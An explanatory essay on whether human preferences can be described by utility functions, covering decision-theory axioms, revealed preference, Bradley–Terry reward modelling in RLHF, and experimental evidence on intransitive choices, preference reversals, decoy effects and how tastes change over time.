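# Why changing and inconsistent human preferences are hard to model, and what this means for AI agents that learn what people want

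## What must be true of a person's wants for a utility function to describe them?

A utility function assigns numbers to options, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. Economists use such functions to describe what people want and to predict what they will choose. Many methods for training AI systems use them too. The system estimates a function from people's choices or judgments, then acts to score well on it. But a utility function can describe a person's wants only if those wants fit together in certain ways. Sceptics doubt that human wants do, or that they stay the same long enough for the numbers to be useful.

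In this field, a "preference" is one person's ranking of one option above another, at a given time and in given circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* explains that a preference is subjective, unlike the claim that one thing is better than another, and comparative, unlike a plain liking. For example, someone who likes curry expresses a preference when she says she would rather have it than pasta tonight. Some preferences are tastes, which depend on how the person likes an experience rather than on facts she could be wrong about. Choosing salad for its crunch is a taste. If she chooses it because she thinks it is the lightest dish on the menu, her preference is not a taste, because she would drop it on learning that the dressing is mostly oil.

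Economists used to think of utility as a quantity of pleasure, and held that people prefer whatever gives them more of it. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had a way to measure such a quantity. His successors started from people's preferences instead and used utility numbers only to record them, so a utility of 5 doesn't mean five units of enjoyment.

### From a ranking to numbers

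Suppose an AI assistant orders dinner for somebody who prefers curry to pasta and pasta to salad. Whether numbers can describe a ranking like hers depends on two rules, which theorists call axioms. Completeness: for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. (Theorists usually state transitivity for "at least as good as", so that it covers ties too.)

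A utility function can describe a person's preferences over a finite set of options if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out this result, the ordinal representation theorem, in its 2025 revision. If every pair of options is compared and the ranking has no circles, one can line the options up from worst to best, let ties share a place, and number the places. Conversely, any two numbers can be compared and "greater than" never runs in a circle, so preferences that numbers describe must be complete and transitive.

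The diner's ranking can therefore be scored curry 3, pasta 2, salad 1, or equally well 100, 5, 1. Both scorings record only the order, so neither can settle whether a coin toss between curry and salad is as good as pasta. The toss averages 2 on the first scoring, which ties with pasta, but 50.5 on the second, where pasta scores 5. The results differ because the spacing between the scores is arbitrary.

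If she also chooses salad over curry, her preferences form a cycle. This isn't necessarily a mistake. She may be thinking about flavour when she compares curry with pasta, price when she compares pasta with salad, and her health when she compares salad with curry. But no utility function can describe these preferences. It would have to give curry a higher number than pasta, pasta a higher number than salad, and salad a higher number than curry, which would make curry's number higher than itself.

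A person's ranking can also have gaps, where she has no preference between two options and doesn't consider them equally good either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Some gaps are harmless, since a diner who knows she wants the curry has no need to rank the other four dishes. If a person's preferences have gaps but no cycles, one can still find numbers that respect every preference she has. But any two numbers can be compared, so they also imply comparisons she never made. A system that scores every option will therefore compare the loss of the pyramids with the loss of the panda, even if the person has not.

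Transitivity can also fail because people can't perceive very small differences. Suppose a coffee drinker has a thousand cups, the first unsweetened and each of the others with one more grain of sugar than the one before. She can't tell any cup from the next, so she is indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains. Numbers can still describe preferences like hers, despite the failure of the textbook axiom, if one cup counts as preferred to another only when the difference between their numbers exceeds a threshold of noticing.

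Transitivity is easy to defend as an ideal, even for people who fall short of it. Donald Davidson compared "preferred to" with "longer than", and doubted that we would still be talking about length if A could be longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A. Others point out that a person with cyclic preferences may pay for a series of swaps that ends with the option she started with. Completeness is harder to defend, because many philosophers think a rational person need not have a judgment about everything, as long as she could fill the gaps without contradiction.

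### From order to strength

An assistant often needs to know more than the order in which a person ranks the dishes. If the curry house sometimes runs out of curry and sends salad instead, the assistant must weigh a chance of curry against the certainty of pasta, so it needs to know how strongly the person prefers one dish to another. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure the strength of these preferences using gambles.

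We can assign the diner's favorite dish, curry, a utility of 1 and her least favorite, salad, a utility of 0. We then offer her a choice between pasta for certain and a gamble that gives her curry with some probability and salad otherwise. She takes the pasta when the chance of curry is 50% and the gamble when it is 90%. At some probability in between, say 70%, she doesn't care which she gets. The gamble is then worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so pasta also has a utility of 0.7. Both earlier scorings ranked the dishes correctly but put pasta too low, with 3, 2, 1 placing it halfway up the scale and 100, 5, 1 placing it about 4% of the way up.

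The procedure takes for granted that she values a gamble at the average of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's achievement was to derive this from conditions on the preferences themselves. They kept completeness and transitivity, now applied to gambles as well as dishes, and added two axioms:

- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. This guarantees that there is a crossing point such as the 70%.
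- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a gamble that yields B with some probability and C otherwise is at least as good as the same gamble with A in B's place. Whatever two gambles have in common should not affect the choice between them.

Independence justifies multiplying utilities by probabilities. Suppose a restaurant will send her pasta or salad with equal chance. She values pasta as much as a gamble with a 70% chance of curry and a 30% chance of salad, so independence lets us replace the pasta with that gamble. She then has a 35% chance of curry and a 65% chance of salad, which is worth 0.35, half of pasta's 0.7.

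Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem of 1944, a person's preferences over gambles satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function on the outcomes represents her as always preferring the gamble with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit. If salad is set at 1 and curry at 5, for example, pasta has to be 3.8. The mathematics is not in dispute, and Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out both the existence and the uniqueness proofs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step. People do dispute whether anyone's preferences meet the axioms, and whether they should. Independence is the most criticized axiom, partly because Maurice Allais found pairs of gambles over which many people violate it without seeming foolish. As the forum post *On The Independence Axiom* points out, a person who meets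 only the other three axioms can still rank gambles and choose consistently among them, though she no longer has to rank them by expected utility.

The theorem gives no way to compare how strongly different people want things. Two diners can have identical scales, with curry at the top and pasta at 0.7, even if one loves curry and the other only dislikes it less than the other dishes. The theorem also doesn't judge what people want, because its axioms constrain the pattern of preferences and not their content. A diner who prefers cold porridge with anchovies to every other dish still has a utility function, as long as their preferences satisfy the axioms. This fits a view that philosophers trace to David Hume, that a preference can be faulted only for clashing with other preferences or for resting on a false belief. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024)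 describes this neutrality about content as a limitation, because an AI system cannot use such a theory to determine which preferences are acceptable to act on.

### Preferences read off from choices

So far the diner has reported her preferences. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to do without reports, and without mental states, by defining preference in terms of choice. On this approach, known as revealed preference, saying that curry is at least as good as pasta for her just means that she takes the curry when pasta is also on the menu.

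Completeness is then almost guaranteed, because faced with a menu she has to do something. The harder requirement is that her choices from different menus be consistent. The Columbia University lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* state that, for a finite set of options, a person's choices from all possible menus fit a single ranking if and only if they pass two tests. If she picks pasta from a long menu, she must also be willing to pick it when other dishes are removed. And if she would take either curry or pasta from a short menu, adding dishes must not leave her willing to take one but not the other.

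Sensible people fail these tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes Erna, a dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl out of politeness but would have taken it if there had been an orange beside it. The entry also gives reasons to distinguish preferences from choices, starting with the fact that a preference is a state of mind and a choice is an act. People have preferences about things they will never get to choose, such as which lottery prize they win. They also choose out of habit or moral commitment, and don't always aim at their own good.

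A person's choices also depend on her beliefs. A diner who orders salad may prefer it to the curry, or may wrongly think the curry contains peanuts. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that if a person's preferences among uncertain prospects satisfy a longer list of axioms, they determine a set of probabilities that represents her beliefs and a utility function that represents her desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* caution that even then, the derived numbers need not match her actual beliefs and desires.

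### The same idea in AI training

Machine learning adopted much of this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function that scores what happens, and the system learns by trial and error to earn a high total score. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell (2000) defined in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the system instead extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A dinner assistant of this kind would go through months of past orders and infer what the diner wanted, assuming those orders were the best way to get it.

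People do not behave optimally, so practitioners usually assume something weaker. They suppose that a person picks each option with a probability that rises with its utility, so that better options win more often but not always. The Bradley–Terry model is the version for two options. In the form that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents, each option has a hidden score, and the difference between the scores fixes the odds:

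probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When two options have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. If curry scores one point above pasta and pasta one point above salad, the diner should choose curry over salad 88% of the time. The formula therefore allows for occasional lapses, but it can't describe a diner who prefers curry to pasta and pasta to salad, yet reliably chooses salad over curry, because it still ranks the options by score and only adds noise to the choices.

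A reward model is trained on human judgments to score AI outputs. Developers typically start from a language model and alter it to produce a single number instead of text. They collect pairs of answers in which a person has marked one as better, then adjust the model until the preferred answers tend to score higher, using the Bradley–Terry formula to relate scores to judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, they then train an AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) analyses this practice in terms of inverse reinforcement learning, which also produces a function meant to represent what people want, but learns it from behaviour rather than comparisons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that aligning a system with such a function assumes that a person's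 preferences are static, complete and independent of context.

### The argument against a single human utility function

An old forum post, *Humans don't generally have utility functions*, argues briefly that people's preferences contain cycles, that no utility function can represent a cycle, and that AI designers therefore can't take a ready-made utility function from the human brain. Commenters quickly found weak spots. One noted that some of the evidence came from majority votes, and a majority's preferences can be cyclic even when each voter's ranking is transitive (the post's author conceded this). Another noted that a function that values all outcomes equally fits any behaviour, so "has a utility function" means little until somebody specifies what the function may depend on. A third suggested that people do have utility functions, but that these change quickly and for trivial reasons.

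These replies pull in different directions because the fuller argument bundles together several claims:

1. People's choices break the axioms.
2. Tastes change, so a function that fits a person now may misdescribe her later.
3. Wants do not follow from one another by logic. That she likes curry and likes ice cream settles nothing about curry ice cream.
4. The same behaviour fits many different accounts of what the person wants.
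5. Therefore an agent cannot simply learn "the" human utility function.

Each of these conditions can hold or fail independently of the others. A diner whose preferences are consistent may stop liking curry in the spring, so that one utility function describes her in January and another in May. Her tastes may be fixed and consistent but not show in her orders, because she eats whatever her companions are having. Or her preferences may stay the same for thirty years but be inconsistent, because she prefers curry to pasta, pasta to salad and salad to curry. If her preferences are transitive, the assistant can infer that she prefers curry to salad from her preferences for curry over pasta and pasta over salad. But it can't use transitivity to infer how she ranks a dish that is new to the menu, even if her preferences satisfy every axiom.

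So the conclusion can mean that no function exists, that one exists but will not last, or that one exists but the evidence is not enough to identify it. These problems call for different remedies. Observing more of the diner's orders would help with dishes she has not tried yet, but it would only confirm a true cycle in her preferences. It also would not distinguish between two accounts of her wants that predict exactly the same orders.

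## Do people's choices contradict one another?

Psychologists have been looking for cycles in people's choices since the 1950s. The search is hard because people often answer the same question differently when they hear it again. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, describe a 1951 experiment in which Mosteller and Nogee repeatedly offered people a gamble with a one-in-three chance of losing 5 cents and a two-in-three chance of winning a prize. One man never took it when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always took it at 16 cents. In between, he sometimes took it, and did so more often as the prize rose. Someone who wavers like this will occasionally produce a cycle by accident, so a single cycle is weak evidence that a person's underlying preferences are cyclical.

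Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, dealt with this by repeating every choice many times and counting a person as preferring A to B only if she chose A more than half the time. Transitivity then requires that if she mostly chooses A over B and B over C, she also mostly chooses A over C, a condition called weak stochastic transitivity. Occasional slips don't violate this condition, and the earlier experiments that Tversky reviewed had found no significant violations.

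### Five gambles that lead in a circle

Tversky built five gambles in which the prize falls as the chance of winning rises.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He expected some people to ignore small differences in the chance of winning. Such a person takes the better chance if the chances differ by more than some threshold, and otherwise takes the bigger prize. Suppose her threshold is 3/24. Neighbouring gambles differ by only 1/24, so she goes by the prize and chooses a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. But a and e differ by 4/24, so she chooses e over a for its better chance, and her preferences form a cycle. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020) point out in *Intransitivity and Transitivity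 of Preferences* that three neighbouring gambles are enough if the threshold is 1/24.

The rule is reasonable. In Tversky's example, an employer hires the applicant with the higher intelligence score unless the two scores are within three points of each other. If they are that close, he hires the more experienced applicant, because the scores aren't reliable enough to show which one is more intelligent.

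Tversky printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance easy to overlook. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who seemed to follow the rule. Over five weekly sessions they made each of the ten possible choices 20 times, mixed in with other gambles, and in each session they played one gamble they had chosen for real money. Six of the eight chose in cycles, almost always where the rule predicted. The first student took the bigger prize in 75% to 85% of the choices between neighbouring gambles, yet 85% of the time chose gamble e over gamble a. In an interview afterwards, another student described the rule almost exactly. He didn't think it could make his choices intransitive, though he wasn't sure.

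Tversky openly hand-picked both the gambles and the people, to test whether reliable cycles can occur at all, not whether people are generally transitive. The results also depended heavily on the spacing of the gambles. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed the telltale pattern in a short test with the original gambles. Only six did when he widened the gaps between the chances of winning, and eight when he lowered the prizes and narrowed the gaps between them.

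### One person with several rankings

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), object that a majority cycle doesn't show that anybody had cyclic preferences. In their example, a professor lets her student name two places on campus and always picks the one closer to where she is teaching. She teaches in a different building each day, so the order from closest to farthest is A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays, and C, A, B on Fridays. Over the term she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Her preferences are never cyclic, because each day she ranks the places by distance. The cycle appears only when her choices are combined across days, just as a majority vote can produce a cycle when no single voter has cyclic preferences.

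A dinner assistant could make the same mistake with a diner whose cravings rotate through the week. But not every pattern can come from somebody who switches between transitive rankings. If she chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, both must hold at least 80% of the time. Each of her rankings is transitive, so she has to choose A over C at least that often. In general:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

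If a person switches between transitive rankings, the rates at which they choose each option over another must satisfy the triangle inequality. Six of Tversky's eight students violated it, but when Regenwetter and his co-authors tested whether chance could explain the violations, only one was statistically significant. The first student, for example, chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60% of the time. Under the inequality, the student should then have chosen a over e at least 30% of the time, or six times in 20, but did so three times. This shortfall is small, and the test across all the student's choices gave a p-value of 0.34.

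Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles at current prices, a second set of cash gambles, and a set with prizes such as coffees and movie rentals. One student significantly violated the inequality in both cash sets, and nobody did in the set with other prizes. They concluded that there was little evidence of intransitive preferences.

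That conclusion is too strong if it means that nobody has them. A test that fails to reject transitive rankings may simply not have enough data to do so. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, instead compared how well rival models accounted for the choices in Tversky's study and four replications. They found the first student's choices about ten times as likely under a model with no restrictions as under a mixture of transitive rankings. Across the five studies, about 35% of the 116 participants gave strong support to a model with majority cycles, and 23% to one that breaks even the triangle inequality. (The 116 include 26 people whom the original experimenters dropped after screening, so the shares among those who took the full test are higher. On the other hand, some of those who took it had been selected for their cycles.)

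The more persuasive result, to my mind at least as strong as the model comparison, is missing from neither side's data: cycles are predictable.

Answers in a separate set of choices suggested that 29 people would produce majority cycles and 31 would not. Twenty of the 29 did, compared with five of the 31, a difference that random mistakes would not produce.

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to examine whether cycles come from wavering. People decide faster and more consistently when they clearly prefer one option, so if wavering caused the cycles, most should include at least one slow choice. In one dataset of choices between lotteries, 54% of majority cycles contained only choices that were fast for that person, and in another 90% did. The working paper also develops a stricter test and claims that some of the cycles can't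 come from any transitive preferences plus noise, even if the preferences vary. The argument depends on speed being a good sign of a clear preference, which is well supported but could fail for somebody who answers quickly out of boredom.

Other researchers find almost no cycles, even where one might expect them. *Risky decision making* examined a choice between two gambles. Gamble A pays $96 with a 90% chance, $14 with a 5% chance and $12 with a 5% chance. Gamble C pays $96 with an 85% chance, $90 with a 5% chance and $12 with a 10% chance. A is better, since C only replaces some of the $96 chance with $90 and the $14 with $12, but many undergraduates choose C. A third gamble, B, pays $96 with a 90% chance and $12 otherwise, so it is worse than A but better than C. If these students recognized the better gamble in the simpler comparisons, they would choose A over B, B over C and still C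 over A, which is a cycle. But using a model that separates true preferences from errors, the paper found that very few participants, if any, had a true cycle. The results also fit poorly with the idea that people's rankings vary randomly, because the bad choices became steadily rarer with practice.

There is less evidence for Tversky's threshold rule than for the cycles he reported. Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices fit any rule of that kind, and Ranyard and colleagues found that a model in which people weigh the difference in chance against the difference in prize mostly fit better. On balance, a minority of people probably do have cyclic preferences over gambles like these, while most people's choices fit one or more transitive rankings.

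### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

A larger and more reliable contradiction appears when experimenters change the question. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired bets that were worth about the same on average. One bet in each pair was likely to win a modest sum, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other offered a bigger prize but was less likely to win, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they priced each bet separately.

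If both answers come from the same utilities, the bet a person chooses should also get the higher price. Often it didn't.

| Participants | Pricing question | Chose the likely bet, priced the big-prize bet higher | Chose the big-prize bet, priced the likely bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary bets | Lowest selling price | 42.5% of pairs | 3.1% |
| 66 students, imaginary bets | Highest buying price | 27.1% | 12.7% |
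| 14 students, real bets | Lowest selling price | 32.1% | 4.8% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students reversed every time they had chosen the likely bet. They rated their preferences just as strong when they reversed as when they didn't, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted the direction of the contradiction. They thought that people who have to name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downward, but not far enough, whereas a choice between two bets offers no such starting point. The second experiment supports this. When the big prize was larger relative to the small one, more people priced the big-prize bet above the other, but no more of them chose it. The size of the possible losses influenced choices but not prices. Asking for buying prices instead of selling prices also removed much of the overpricing. Selling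 prices for the big-prize bets averaged $3.56 above the bets' expected value, while buying prices averaged 4 cents below it.

The third experiment was designed to rule out carelessness. The experimenter reminded each student of his earlier answers, urged him to reconsider, and used a selling procedure in which the student did best by naming the lowest amount he would actually accept for a bet. The reversals still occurred. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, then found them among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, including on bets that lose money on average.

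Economists were suspicious of preference reversal, and David Grether and Charles Plott expected it to vanish, or at least shrink a great deal, under stronger incentives and stricter controls. Loomes and Pogrebna recount that it persisted in Grether and Plott's 1979 experiment and that many later experimenters have reproduced it easily.

A reversal could still come from a cycle in someone's preferences. Suppose a woman prefers the big-prize bet to $5, $5 to the likely bet, and the likely bet to the big-prize bet. She would honestly price the big-prize bet above $5 and the likely bet below $5, yet choose the likely bet over the big-prize bet. To test whether this happens, Loomes and Pogrebna had people choose repeatedly between bets and sure sums of money, and worked out from those choices what each bet was worth to them. The reversals largely disappeared, and the few that remained were small.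 When the same people had to state a price directly, reversals were common again.

So in these experiments, people's choices mostly agree with one another but conflict with the prices they give for the options. The dinner assistant may therefore get different rankings from the same person on the same evening by asking "curry or pasta?" and "how much would you pay for each?" Asking each question ten more times would make each ranking more precise but wouldn't make the two agree.

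### Decoys and arbitrary prices

Choices can also depend on which other options are available. Suppose the diner is torn between a cheap curry that takes an hour to arrive and an expensive pasta that takes fifteen minutes. Then she sees that a third restaurant offers the same pasta, but it costs more and takes twenty-five minutes. She has no reason to order this second pasta, since the first is cheaper and faster. But the comparison makes the first pasta look good, and she may now order it instead of the curry. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported this pattern in 1982, and researchers call it the decoy effect or attraction effect.

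The decoy effect is a more serious problem for variable rankings than Tversky's cycles are. If the diner's ranking at a given moment puts the first pasta top of three dishes, the same ranking still puts it top when the third is removed. This is true of every ranking she might have, so adding a dish should never make an existing dish more popular. If a decoy does make a dish more popular, variable rankings can explain it only if the menu affects which ranking she is likely to have.

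It is less clear how often this happens outside the laboratory. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin (2014) found that the effect showed up when experimenters described the options with numbers, much as a food app lists prices, delivery times and star ratings. It mostly did not appear when people saw pictures or experienced the options themselves, as they might at a buffet.

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) found that an arbitrary number can also affect how much people say they would pay. They asked students whether they would buy various goods at a price formed from the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits tended to name higher prices. Each student still priced the goods in a sensible order, offering more for the better of two wines, for example. An observer who saw only how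 a student priced one wine relative to the other would therefore not notice the effect of the digits.

Replications have had mixed results. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found very weak effects of this kind for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. The experiments give stronger evidence that a first price can influence later ones than that the effect is usually large.

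### Are the preferences there before anyone asks?

Slovic (1995) took the reversals as evidence that people generally construct a preference when somebody asks for it, from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have (summarized in *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026). People think of money when asked about price, and of the chance of winning when asked to choose between bets. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) goes further and treats asking as an intervention that helps to form the preference.

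Constructed preferences can still be orderly. Loomes and Pogrebna found a high degree of regularity within choices and within prices, which suggests two orderly procedures rather than guesswork. Srivastava and Schrater (2015), in *Learning What to Want*, offer a formal model of how such a procedure might work. Their decision-maker remembers which options were acceptable on past occasions instead of storing utilities. She estimates how likely each option is to be acceptable now, giving more weight to occasions when the menu resembled the present one. Depending on her history of past choices, her preferences may fit an ordinary ranking well or shift with the menu, and Srivastava and Schrater claim that this accounts for all the major context effects.

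The rival view is that people have stable utilities hidden by random error. Economists call models of this kind random utility models, and the Bradley–Terry formula is one. The professor who walks to the nearest meeting place fits another version, in which the utilities themselves vary. Such models easily account for Mosteller and Nogee's gambler, who wavered most when he was closest to indifferent. They also account for reversals that occur about equally often in both directions.

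Reversals that go mainly one way are much harder to explain as random mistakes. Suppose 60% of people truly prefer the likely bet, and everybody makes a mistake 20% of the time, both when choosing and when pricing. A reversal requires exactly one mistake. The predicted kind, choosing the likely bet but pricing the big-prize bet higher, then occurs in 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of cases, and so does the opposite kind. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, the rates were 42.5% and 3.1%. Different error rates for choosing and pricing would make the two kinds unequally common, but in all three of their experiments people usually chose the likely bet and usually priced the big-prize bet higher. With one error rate for each task, that can only happen if people are wrong at least half the time in one of them, and then it's hard to see how that task measures their preferences.

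A defender of stable utilities can reply that errors needn't be symmetrical. Kenneth MacCrimmon and Martin Smith suggested in 1986 that people are unsure what a bet is worth to them and pick a price from a range that seems reasonable. Since nobody would price a bet above its top prize, people can hardly overprice a bet that pays $4 nearly every time, but they can easily overprice one that might pay $16. Errors like these would produce reversals in the predicted direction. But they depend on the question, so anyone who wants to recover the stable utilities has to know how each kind of question distorts the answers. The two views then predict much the same behaviour, and differ mainly over whether people had a definite preference to distort.

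Ghafouri and colleagues, who write about the human judgments used to train AI systems, accept the random utility reading in some cases. If a person chooses answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts, they think it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference for A. But someone with no opinion who always picks the first answer would also choose A 75% of the time if A appeared first in three out of four contexts.

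## How much do tastes change, and can people foresee it?

A diner who picked curry in January picks pasta in May. She may now like curry less, which would be a preference change, meaning a lasting difference between her earlier and later preferences. Or she may have been nearly indifferent all along, in which case the different answers are noise and either could have gone the other way. We can't tell which from one answer in each month.

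Asking a person the same question repeatedly in one sitting can help separate inconsistency from a change in taste, because her tastes have no time to change between answers. Suppose she picks curry 90% of the time in January and 30% of the time in May. Two answers from the same January evening disagree 18% of the time, and two from the same May evening disagree 42% of the time, an average of 30%. But a January answer and a May answer disagree 66% of the time. The extra 36 points come from the change in her tastes, and equal the square of the difference between the two rates (0.6 × 0.6). If she had picked curry 90% of the time in both months, answers from different months would disagree 18% of the time, the same as answers from a single evening.

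This method isn't foolproof, because she may remember her first answer and repeat it, which hides noise. The extra disagreement could also come from her mood or hunger on a single evening, and not from a lasting change. To rule that out, somebody would have to question her on several evenings each month.

### Thirteen weeks of ratings

Long-running studies of how people change mostly track broad personality traits, not what people like to eat or do at weekends. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, collected data on these everyday preferences. They were building a test of whether AI assistants notice when a user's preferences change, and needed to know how often real people's preferences change. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants completed seven surveys about two weeks apart. Each time, they rated 52 preferences, ranging from food to risk, on a seven-point scale. They also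 described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, picked six preferences it might affect, and rated those. At the next survey, they reported whether the event had happened and rated the same six again. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

Li and colleagues counted an event as changing a person's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that had happened or were underway and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this definition (95% confidence interval 13% to 22%). This percentage depends heavily on the three-point threshold.

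| Smallest move that counts | Events after which two to five of the six ratings moved that far |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

The first row probably includes a lot of noise. If each rating had a 36% chance of moving by a point or more at random, independently of the others, about 70% of events would qualify even if nobody's preferences had changed. Someone hesitating between a 5 and a 6 could easily produce a one-point move. Hesitation is less likely to explain a three-point move, so 17.5% is the more useful figure. Still, a 13% chance of a random three-point move per rating would be enough to produce it. That chance seems high for attentive people, but these surveys were tiring. The first asked for 52 ratings and six forecasts of each. Li and colleagues don't describe asking any question twice in one sitting, so we can't directly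 estimate the noise and subtract it.

Another way to deal with noise is to compare people who went through an event with people who didn't, because noise would not make one group's answers differ consistently from the other's. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026) does this for patience, meaning how much weight people say they give to later rewards. Survey respondents interviewed within weeks of an Italian earthquake in 2009 reported much less patience than respondents interviewed earlier that year. Their patience was still low in 2011 and 2013, and a comparison with a second group, chosen by location, showed the same pattern. Patience is not a taste and an earthquake is not a typical event, so the result may not apply to how tastes change in ordinary life.

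The main HorizonBench estimate has no such comparison. Li and colleagues recorded which events were delayed or cancelled but left them out of the estimate. Because they released the data, others can check whether preferences changed less when events didn't happen as planned. If preferences changed just as much, the 17.5% would be weak evidence about the effect of events.

The figure does not describe preferences in general, because participants picked the six preferences they thought the event might affect. They were also an unusual group. All but one were recorded as aged 18 to 39, 80% were single, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. People who rate things for a living may give steadier answers than others, or quicker and more careless ones. Age may matter too, since Kanwal and Tran review research in which adolescents give more weight to novelty and social approval, while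 older people give more to close relationships.

### Second thoughts about who gets a kidney

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) did repeat questions within a session. They showed people pairs of hypothetical patients and asked which should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that people would not recognize them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart.

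On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were steadiest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and changed their answers more when the considerations were evenly balanced. Keswani and colleagues take this link between instability and the difficulty of the decision as a sign that the instability isn't just random noise. But noise would produce the same pattern, since people waver most when they are nearly indifferent, as Mosteller and Nogee's gambler did.

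Their score also pools answers from the same session with answers from different sessions, so it can't separate change from noise, even though the study's design would allow it. They found better evidence of real change by fitting a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session and checking how often the models from two sessions predicted the same choice of patient. Agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew. If the differences were only noise, sessions a week apart should have agreed as well as sessions two days apart. The correlation between gap and agreement was weak (−0.12), which suggests some drift over these few days but not much.

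Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, such as a judgment that develops with experience and reflection, from arbitrary ones, such as those caused by tiredness or wandering attention. They think an AI system that learns from people's moral judgments should follow the legitimate changes and ignore the others, but the two can look the same. Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, and they may have either worked out what mattered to them or become tired and started taking shortcuts. Researchers couldn't tell which from the choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues want them to collect people's reasons as well.

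Someone who changes a moral judgment, for example by deciding that a patient's criminal record shouldn't count, may conclude that her earlier answers were mistaken. But a diner who stops liking curry in May wasn't mistaken to like it in January. An assistant that orders her dinner therefore only needs to know whether her new taste will last beyond tonight, not whether it is better reasoned than the old one.

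### What makes a taste change?

Repeated exposure alone can change what people like. In a 1982 study, the psychologist Patricia Pliner had students taste unfamiliar tropical fruit juices, some juices many times and others only a few. The more often students had tasted a juice, the more they tended to like it. People can also learn to like the flavours of foods that have satisfied their hunger. So people's tastes depend partly on what they have already eaten, and a few weeks of someone else's cooking may change what they order.

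Choosing may also change tastes, though this is harder to demonstrate. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate a set of household products, let each choose one of two products to keep, and then asked for new ratings. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen product and fall for the rejected one. Brehm attributed this to cognitive dissonance, arguing that people feel uncomfortable giving up something attractive and ease the discomfort by deciding that it wasn't so attractive.

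More than fifty years later, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman rates a toaster and a lamp at 5 each, but her ratings are imprecise, and her true ratings would be 5.5 for the toaster and 4.5 for the lamp. She will probably choose the toaster. If her second ratings are accurate, the toaster rises by half a point and the lamp falls by half a point. Her choice revealed a difference that her first ratings had missed, without changing her preferences. Chen and Risen confirmed the problem by having people evaluate the options twice before choosing. By the second evaluation, the option that people later chose had already gained on the other.

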